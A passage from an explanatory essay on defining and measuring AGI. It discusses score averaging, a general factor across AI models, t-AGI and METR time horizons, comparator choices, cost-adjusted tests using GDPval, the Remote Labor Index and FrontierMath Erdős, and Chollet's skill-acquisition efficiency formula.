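Here x is the score in each domain, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The result is the ordinary average when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, so setting p to ½ gives a compromise between the two.

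| Profile | Total | Ordinary average | Average with p = ½ | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 in all ten domains | 60 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 in six domains, 0 in four | 60 | 6 | 3.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 5.7 | 4.9 | 0 |

These averages all reach 10 only when all ten domains score 10, so the choice of average does not affect the threshold for AGI, which Hendrycks and colleagues put at 100%. It does affect how far below the threshold a system seems to be, so GPT-5's score of 57% is weak support for the claim that it was more than halfway to AGI.

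Another Google DeepMind team, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), avoids the problem by not calculating a total. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes testing a system and a large sample of people on the same tasks and reporting, for each of ten faculties, the percentage of people the system outperforms. Eight of the faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

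Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier proposals, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for covering too little of human cognition and lacking solid comparisons with people. For example, the table of scores gives GPT-5 a 7 for reasoning, but we can't tell from it how many adults would score 7 or better. But Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems, and researchers still lack good tests for several of the faculties, including attention, learning and metacognition.

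### Do AI abilities rise together?

A single total would hide less if a system's abilities tended to rise and fall together, as people's partly do. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the factor common to these tests *g*, for general intelligence, and it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. "General" here means that abilities are correlated, not that there are many of them.

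Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as test takers and benchmarks as tests. On five benchmarks of general knowledge, arithmetic, harder mathematics, coding and advanced science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. This is partly because newer models tend to be better at everything, but the factor still accounted for 77% after Krakauer removed the time trend.

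He then compared models from different periods on four of the benchmarks. The factor's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer takes this as a sign that AI systems are becoming more specialised.

The evidence for a decline is weak. The 64% comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor. With four models, three factors always account for all the variation, so the largest must account for at least a third even if the scores are unrelated. When he instead added models one at a time and kept the older ones, the share on the same four benchmarks stayed above 90%. The benchmarks may also have caused some of the drop. Once the best models all score near the maximum, the small remaining differences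 are largely chance, and chance differences on one test do not predict those on another.

Even a very strong general factor would show only that models that are better at coding also tend to be better at science, not that a model has the full range of human abilities. If every model scores zero for storing memories, there are no differences to correlate, so the gap does not appear in the analysis.

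### Grading by time

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed grading systems by the length of the tasks they can handle. His term "t-AGI" covers any system that does better than most experts at the majority of cognitive tasks when each expert has only time t for the task. The time limit applies only to the experts, so a system that needs an hour to beat what they do in a minute still counts as a 1-minute AGI.

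| Time t | Examples of tasks on which the system must beat most experts |
|---|---|
| 1 second | recognising objects, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | answering questions about a short text, looking up a fact |
| 1 hour | sitting an exam, diagnosing a patient, writing a short article |
| 1 day | reviewing a scientific paper, negotiating a business deal |
| 1 month | supervising a large project, becoming proficient in a new field |
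| 1 year | almost everything, since people can usually divide longer projects into parts |

In 2023 Ngo thought that the systems of the time were 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs. He expected longer tasks to be harder because even people struggle to stay coherent for long. A model that works for longer also moves further from the situations in its training data, and developers need more time and computing power to train it on long tasks.

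Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though. A chess grandmaster can judge a position in one second, but only after years of practice. An engineer who has spent a month studying a new kind of sensor can answer questions about it immediately. Ngo answers that the research is itself a 1-month task, and that it would be unfair to test a system only on the questions one engineer happened to study. But two 1-month tasks can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Summarising an enormous book may take a person a month, but it would probably be much easier for a language model than a month of original engineering.

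### How METR measures a time horizon

Nobody has tested AI systems against most experts on most tasks, so t-AGI remains a definition without a measurement. The nearest measured counterpart is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and the procedure has four steps:

1. People with relevant expertise do a set of tasks while METR records how long they take.
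2. The AI model attempts the same tasks, with about eight runs per task according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model an even chance.

The curve is a logistic regression, which in this case can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

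Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also charts an 80% horizon, which is considerably shorter than the 50% horizon. If β were 0.6, a figure chosen only for illustration, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model runs.

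METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In May, METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

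Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* put the doubling time at 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Later estimates are closer to four months. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put it at 4.2 months for the 80% horizon.

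METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable when measured with the task set it was using in May 2026. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that the longest tasks in the original set took people 16 hours. If a model succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how the curve continues. Suppose a model completes 70% of the 16-hour tasks. The formula gives a horizon of 33 hours if the curve's slope, β, is 0.8 and 69 hours if β is 0.4, and the set has no tasks above 16 hours to show which is right.

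The scale is also uneven at shorter lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. An increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. GPT-4's 3.5 minutes is near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the rapid growth in time horizons after GPT-4 may have required less improvement than it appears.

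A model with a 12-hour horizon is not a 12-hour AGI in Ngo's sense. The tasks behind METR's original horizons were all in software engineering or research, while his definition covers most cognitive tasks. His definition also requires the model to do better than most experts, whereas METR requires it to complete a task half the time.

METR has since tried harder kinds of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents its evaluations of abilities relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse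 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for these weak results is that developers can more easily train models by trial and reward on code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, than on tasks where success is a matter of judgement.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI does in real work. He says the 80% horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google and uses little from Anthropic, which he says has not published comparable detail, so his argument may not hold for every leading developer. It is still a reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an employer could hand to an AI.

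### Which people should AI be compared with?

The scales use different comparators.

| Scale | Comparator |
|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | adults who have the relevant skill |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | a well-educated adult |
| Burnell and colleagues | a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school |
| t-AGI | most experts, with a time limit |
| METR's time horizon | people with relevant expertise |

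The main argument for comparing AI with an ordinary educated person is that people are the only known example of general intelligence. No single human could match specialists in every field, so a standard based on them seems to measure something other than the general intelligence people have. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction when they describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

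But definitions based on ordinary people can also set a standard that few people meet. Hendrycks and colleagues include only abilities that well-educated people frequently have, but they require all of them for a full score. Their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, Iran's Guardian Council and an integral. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one. A deaf person would lose most of the points for hearing, however intelligent they were.

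The same thing happens with medians. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the human sample. But only one person in 1,024 would score above the median in all ten if the faculties were independent, and half of all people would if they were perfectly correlated. Human abilities are positively but imperfectly correlated, so the true share lies somewhere in between, and a system with that profile is more even across the faculties than most people are.

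The case for comparing AI with specialists starts from what people use AI for. Ngo objects that beating most people at chess or programming means very little, because most people have hardly any experience of either. Todd points out that employers hire specialists, which supports the same comparison. One AI system can run as many copies, each doing different work, so it matters less as an objection that no single human could do every job. An employer would naturally compare such a system with a whole workforce.

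Graders can easily slip from comparing a system with skilled adults to comparing it with people in general. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults as their standard, but they justify DALL-E 2's Expert grade by saying that its images are better than most people could draw. Most people draw badly, so a comparison with professional illustrators might well have produced a lower grade.

Evaluators also differ over which tools people may use in the comparison. Burnell and colleagues would give people and machines the same instructions and tools. Morris and colleagues would decide task by task. They suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety technology, since that is the driver it would replace.

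Matching specialists is usually harder than matching ordinary adults, but a system can do the first and still fail at the second. GPT-4 passed a bar exam that most adults would fail, yet it could not recall a conversation from the day before, which almost any adult can do. If all the specialist tasks are short and self-contained, a system with no lasting memory can pass every one of them. Comparison with ordinary adults is therefore better for finding which human abilities a system lacks. Comparison with specialists is more useful when deciding whether a person or a system should draft a contract.

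## What does it take to match experts at their price?

An employer choosing between a person and an AI system will consider the price of the work as well as its quality. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which concerns this kind of choice but doesn't mention price. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 put less emphasis on AGI, but Todd still counts the charter's wording among the four most prominent definitions.

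"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs or wages. Suppose an economy has 60 clerks who earn $30,000 a year, 30 engineers who earn $100,000 and 10 executives who earn $300,000. A system that can do only the clerks' work can do 60% of the jobs, but those jobs earn only 23% of the wages. Another system might do four-fifths of the tasks in every job but no job in full, because each still needs a person for the rest.

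Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, describe the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. An AI agent passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would call AI "transformative", a term he prefers to AGI, once it passed for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs, a measure that counts jobs by their wages. Todd reads the charter more strictly, as requiring that employers would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which is a good deal more than "most".

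The charter does not exclude physical work either. If physical work counts and makes up more than half of the total, no system without a body can qualify, however good it is at law or programming. Todd avoids the problem by treating remote work as one milestone and all economically important work, including handling objects, as a later one.

"Outperform" is also ambiguous, since it could mean better work or better value. Some definitions specify whether price matters. A long-running survey of AI researchers covers machines that do every task "better and more cheaply" than people, while TED-AI, a milestone that some forecasters use, requires a system to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, whatever the price. A reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used $100 billion in profit as its test, which measures a company's income more than a system's ability.

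### The cost of an accepted result

A cost-adjusted test counts a system's success only if the whole cost of getting an acceptable result, checking included, is no higher than an expert's. Let r be the cost of running the system once, v the cost of checking the result, and p the chance that the result is acceptable. If attempts are independent and the check always tells good results from bad ones, a user needs 1/p attempts on average. Each attempt costs r + v, so the system passes if

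$$\frac{r+v}{p} \le h \times w$$

where h is the number of hours an expert needs and w is the expert's hourly wage.

Suppose an expert needs 4 hours at $100 an hour. The system costs $20 a run and succeeds 60% of the time.

| | With a $50 check | With a $250 check |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | $70 | $270 |
| One accepted result | about $117 | $450 |
| The expert's price | $400 | $400 |

The same model passes with the cheaper check and fails with the more expensive one. It breaks even when the check costs $220. With a $250 check, the system would fail even if it cost nothing to run, because the checks alone would cost about $417 for each accepted result. Raising the success rate would help more than lowering the price. With a success rate of 67.5%, the system would break even with the $250 check.

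When running costs are very small and the checker earns the same wage as the expert, the wage cancels out of the formula. The system then passes if the time needed to check its work, as a fraction of the time an expert needs to do the work, is lower than its success rate. For example, a system that succeeds 30% of the time is worth using if checking takes less than 30% as long as doing the work.

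The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the chance that the next one succeeds. But a system may fail at a task because it cannot do it, and then repeated attempts only waste money. A cautious user would try once and hand any failure to the expert. In the example, this costs $230 on average with the $50 check and $430 with the $250 check, so the verdicts stay the same but the saving with the cheaper check is much smaller.

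Checks also miss errors. Suppose the $50 check lets through one in ten bad results, and each costs $5,000 to fix later. In 100 attempts, the system produces 60 good results and 40 bad ones, and the check passes all the good ones and 4 of the bad ones. The attempts and checks cost $7,000 and the missed errors cost $20,000, so each of the 64 accepted results costs about $422, more than the expert charges. But experts make mistakes too. If one in 50 of the expert's results contained a hidden error that was equally expensive to fix, the expert's real price would be $500 and the system would pass again.

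### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), which introduces OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, makes almost the same calculation with real measurements. The benchmark covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts, whose members earn a total of $3 trillion a year. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

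To score a model, other experts in the same occupation compare its work with the human professional's without being told which is which. The comparison is not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. It is also partly a matter of taste: two experts agree on the better product only 71% of the time. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models in the original paper. Graders considered its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

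In OpenAI's cost figures, checking GPT-5's work removes most of its price advantage. A professional's work on one of the public tasks cost $361 on average, while running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents, 474 times less. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review GPT-5's work, at a cost of $86, and that work beat the professional's only 39% of the time. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected cost is about $222 per accepted result, which makes GPT-5 only 1.6 times cheaper. If the expert instead does the task alone after one failed attempt, GPT-5 is 1.18 times cheaper.

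These estimates are too harsh on GPT-5 in one respect, because they count every result that did not beat the professional's as a failure. OpenAI asked other experts to review a sample of the losing work, and they rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. The most common rating was usable but weaker than the human version. If a client accepted everything usable, GPT-5 would succeed at least 82% of the time and an accepted result would cost about $105. That may be good enough for many employers, but merely usable work does not meet a definition that requires a system to "outperform" people.

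Other omissions favour GPT-5. OpenAI's calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong work, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, which is at most 1.8% of all its work. If reviewers missed one in ten of these mistakes and each missed one cost $50,000, the price of an accepted result would rise from $222 to about $450, well above the professional's price. The one in ten and $50,000 figures are invented, but they show that very rare errors can make GPT-5 more expensive than the professional.

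The calculation also leaves out the work of writing a clear request. GPT-5 performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave it shorter requests that left it to work out where to find the data and how to approach the problem. In an ordinary office somebody has to do this preparation, and an expert working alone does it as part of the job.

The savings come from an expert and a model working together, and the expert still does a large part of the work, spending 109 minutes reviewing each attempt. The savings are therefore weak evidence about the "highly autonomous" systems in OpenAI's charter.

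### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could finish whole freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed the benchmark, which has 240 projects. Most come from freelancers on the platform Upwork who sold the researchers samples of their past work, along with the client's instructions and files. The projects include product animations, architectural plans, music arrangements and data analysis. On average, a project took the freelancer 28.9 hours and cost about $633, though half cost $200 or less.

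An agent receives the instructions and files and must deliver the finished project. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether it meets the instructions at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators judge each project by majority vote, with 94.4% agreement.

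Only 2.5% of the best agent's projects passed when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Agents produced childish drawings, cut videos short, left out files and drew a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Pass rates have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. By October, Scale Labs' leaderboard showed 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project out of 240.

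Part of the increase came from better harnesses. Early agents had one hour for each project and lacked much of the relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The developers had also raised the maximum spending on each project from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better models, better tools and larger budgets.

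Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure of how much AI could lower the cost of all the projects. They add up the cost of the cheapest successful method, human or AI, for each project. When the AI fails, they count only the freelancer's price. The total is right for a client who knows in advance which projects an agent can do, but too low for one who has to find out. Suppose five projects cost $200 each from a freelancer, and an agent costs $50 a project and succeeds at one. The measure gives $850, a saving of 15%. A client who tries the agent on all five spends $250 on the agent and $800 on freelancers, or $1,050, before paying anyone to check the results.

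It is hard to make checking cheaper. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, adjusted it to agree overall with human evaluators on older models, and then tested it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. People must therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and at least 55% of the Opus 4.8 projects it accepted.

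A bathroom design by GPT-5.5 illustrates the difficulty. The client wanted a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and did not match the picture. Anyone who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work, and finding the problem required opening the 3D model in professional software.

### Why the two benchmarks differ

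In February 2026, the best models scored 74% on GDPval but about 4% on the Remote Labor Index, even though both benchmarks compare a model's work with a professional's and count ties as successes.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | experts wrote them, based on their own work | mostly past freelance projects |
| Average human time | about 7 hours | about 29 hours |
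| Typical output | reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| A system succeeds if | graders consider its work as good or better | its work is as good and a reasonable client would accept it |
| Top score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The evidence is mixed for the obvious explanation, that the projects are longer. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took people longer. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as human working time increased, and if anything rose slightly. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, also counts against the explanation. Its tasks take only about two hours, yet the best model in February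 2026 scored 30%, far below the top score on GDPval. However, its developers deliberately made the tasks hard for models, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.

The type of output probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening in a web browser. This favoured multimedia work and excluded back-end programming, for example. Brand and Burnham point out that AI models in general are weaker at multimedia work than at text. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suit language models much better.

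The standards differ too. A GDPval grader chooses between two products and may prefer the model's even if both have faults, while a freelance project can fail because of one missing file. But GDPval compares models with professionals chosen for long experience and strong careers, so its human standard is not obviously lower.

Neither score measures the share of "economically valuable work" that AI can do. Both benchmarks leave out physical work and tasks that require talking to clients or colleagues, and neither weights its results by how much of each kind of work the economy needs. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* uses another selection of work, with 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries, and the best system passes 45.9% of them. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI systems with very high scores on such benchmarks would change how people work more than they would replace workers. Workers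 would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

### What a larger budget buys

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a benchmark in September 2026 that makes the role of the budget unusually clear. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, picked them for their difficulty and interest, and required that a solution be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

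The AI has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In the formula, this makes v almost zero but raises r, sometimes enormously. An OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the unit distance conjecture, with an 18-page proof. A later version in Lean needed 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to prove a known result that the Lean library lacked.

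Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and various changes to the setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems.

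| | Benchmark run | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Total spending | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Spending for each problem solved | about $10,000 | over $44,000 |

The solutions to the three extra problems cost between $363 and $1,384 each, so none could have counted under the benchmark's $300 limit. Luck and the changed setup may also have helped, since Astra solved two of the three problems in only one of three attempts each. Even so, whether Astra could solve a particular problem would depend on how much someone was willing to spend.

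The successful attempts cost little compared with the total, and the cheapest was $47. Most of the money went on failures, including 172 attempts at other problems that produced no solution. Astra solved one problem in six out of six attempts and another in four out of four. The simple formula assumes independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, which is far from what happened here. A proof costs a few hundred dollars for someone who already knows which problems the model can solve, but tens of thousands for someone who has to search for them.

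For this reason, we can learn little from the price of a single successful attempt alone. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom complain that AI companies announce mathematical successes without saying how many problems they tried or what they spent, which they call "a numerator without a denominator." According to the same source, people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. They are evidence that AI can do the mathematics, but nobody can apply a cost test to them without knowing how much was spent and how many attempts failed.

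The comparison also lacks a cost for human experts. If a mathematician costs $150,000 a year, $44,000 buys about three and a half months of work. Nobody knows whether a mathematician could solve one of these problems in that time, and experts have failed for decades to solve many of them. In *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs*, the statistician Nate Silver asks what mathematicians would have achieved with the same money and strong incentives. The post also argues that a low price for Astra's results should include the failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model. The development cost per result depends on how widely people use the model. If development cost $1 billion, that adds $1 per task over a billion tasks, but $1 million per proof if the model only ever produces a thousand proofs.

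### Is the price of a completed task falling?

The price of running a model once, the price of an accepted result and the price of the best available result can move in different directions. The first two do so in OpenAI's 2025 figures for GDPval. The running costs in this table are calculated from the ratios in the paper, and the last column applies the formula with a review cost of $86.

| Model | Beats the professional | Cost of one run | Cost of an accepted result |
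|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | about $690 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | about $300 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | about $250 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | about $220 |

GPT-5 cost about eleven times as much to run as GPT-4o, but each accepted result cost less than a third as much because the expert had fewer failures to review. Using GPT-4o in this way would have cost nearly twice as much as leaving the work to the expert. The table also implies that cheaper computing would hardly matter for this kind of work, since an accepted result would still cost about $220 if GPT-5 were free.

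The Remote Labor Index gives a less favourable picture for 2026. Its developers have published spending limits but not average spending, so dividing the limit by the success rate gives only an upper bound on the cost of each completed project: $1,200 when the benchmark came out, $600 for Claude Opus 4.8 and about $950 for Claude Fable 5. These figures exclude the cost of checking the work. The bound is higher for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8 because Fable 5 costs more per token and had a budget three times as large.

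The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI held the tasks and the review cost fixed while the success rate tripled. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, and the extra ones were probably harder, so its higher bound does not mean that the same project became more expensive. To estimate the trend fairly, one would have to track the cost of a fixed set of projects, which neither source does for the models of late 2026. There is good evidence that better models lowered the price of an accepted result on GDPval in 2025, but no clear evidence yet that the price of work at the limit of what AI can do is falling.

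### When should cost count?

Cost belongs in a definition meant to identify AI that will replace workers, but it makes the threshold depend on things outside the system, such as wages and chip prices. Suppose one run costs $120, checking the result takes half an hour, an expert needs four hours to do the task, and the system succeeds 60% of the time. Where experts and checkers earn $100 an hour, an accepted result costs about $283, compared with $400 from an expert, so the system passes. Where they earn $30 an hour, it costs $225, compared with $120 from an expert, so the system fails. If cheaper chips then cut the cost of a run to $50, an accepted result would cost about $108 at the lower wage, and the system would pass even though its abilities had not changed.

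The system itself could even move the threshold. If AI took over much of a profession's work, wages might fall until some people were cheaper than the system again. The system could then fail a strict cost test and no longer count as an AGI. Fixing the test's wages and prices in advance, for example at their level in a particular country and year, would avoid this.

A cost test can exclude the systems that matter most for research. An AI that could do everything a leading scientist does, but at five times the cost, would fail the test in every field. Yet a government or company that wanted a vaccine quickly might still run ten thousand copies, because it could not find or train that many scientists at any wage. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician, told Quanta Magazine that AI models are already "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done", and this does not depend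 on whether they are cheaper than mathematicians. In his list of milestones, Todd requires AI to do remote work for no more than a skilled person would cost, but he sets no price for automating scientific research or the development of AI.

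## Must an AGI learn from as little experience as a person?

Grading scales and cost tests judge a system by the work it can do, regardless of how it learned to do it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill alone reveals little about intelligence, because developers can increase it as much as they like by building knowledge of a task into the system by hand, as Deep Blue's programmers did for chess, or by training it on more examples. Both methods can make the system better at that task without making it any better at learning others.

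Chollet's simplest example is a program that stores situations and the right response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the response. Such a program could master any video game, since developers can generate unlimited practice, but it could not handle situations very different from its stored examples. Chollet sees a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, which trained on 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

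Like Mitchell, Chollet considers high skill better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game with abilities that also work on other things, but a machine may have become good at it without such abilities. Chollet uses this argument to answer the complaint that critics move the goalposts whenever a machine masters a new task. He thinks people should never have treated chess as a sign of machine intelligence, so the critics were right to stop.

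### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

$$\text{value} \times \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. The parts have these meanings:

- Value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. Someone who wants to measure human-like intelligence gives high values to tasks that matter to people.
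- Skill is the level the system has to reach.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the learner cannot get from its starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the practice cases.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts learning.
- Experience is the relevant and new information the system receives while it practises, as a fraction of the solution. Repeated information counts again only if the system failed to absorb it earlier.

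The full formula also averages over different courses of practice, so a learner that reaches the required skill only some of the time gets a lower score.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar part. It measures how much a learner has to add to the simplest rule that fits its known examples to handle new cases. Suppose a learner has to label points on a line and knows that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but it fails if −0.1 is also true. A program that stores the two known points and copies the label of the nearest one gets −0.1 right, but it takes more space to write down.

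The table compares three systems that reach the same skill on the same task. The numbers are invented, with value and skill both set to 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| System prepared for this task | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Although the prepared system needed the least practice, it scores lowest because it started with most of the answer. But priors include only information relevant to the task, so a model's knowledge of French history hardly affects its score for learning a new card game. The amount of training text alone therefore does not determine how a model would score on new tasks.

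The formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so, like Legg and Hutter's measure, it cannot be calculated exactly. Chollet offers it as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

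Chollet also describes general intelligence as a spectrum, so his formula sets no threshold for AGI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, sets one in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which requires an AGI to be able to learn everything people can, at least as efficiently as they do.

### What "efficient" refers to

A claim that people learn more efficiently than machines can refer to three different quantities:

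- the data that goes into training, before anyone uses the system
- the examples or attempts the system needs to pick up a new task within one session
- the learning that lasts from one session to later ones.

A system can do well at one kind of learning and badly at others. GPT-4, for instance, could pick up a new rule within a conversation but not retain it after the conversation ended.

Training data is usually compared with the words a child hears. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts this at 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounds the total up to 100 million. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is about 150,000 tokens for each of the child's 100 million words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports more than twice as much training data for a newer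 model.

| Model | Training tokens | Multiple of 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.8 trillion | 18,000 |
| Llama 3 | about 15 trillion | 150,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 330,000 |

These ratios are rough. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a common rule of thumb for English, Llama 3's ratio falls to about 112,000. More importantly, Llama 3 and a child end up with different knowledge. A quarter of Llama 3's training tokens were mathematics and reasoning and another 17% were computer code, most of which a 12-year-old has never seen. Children also learn from seeing, touching and talking to people, which a word count leaves out.

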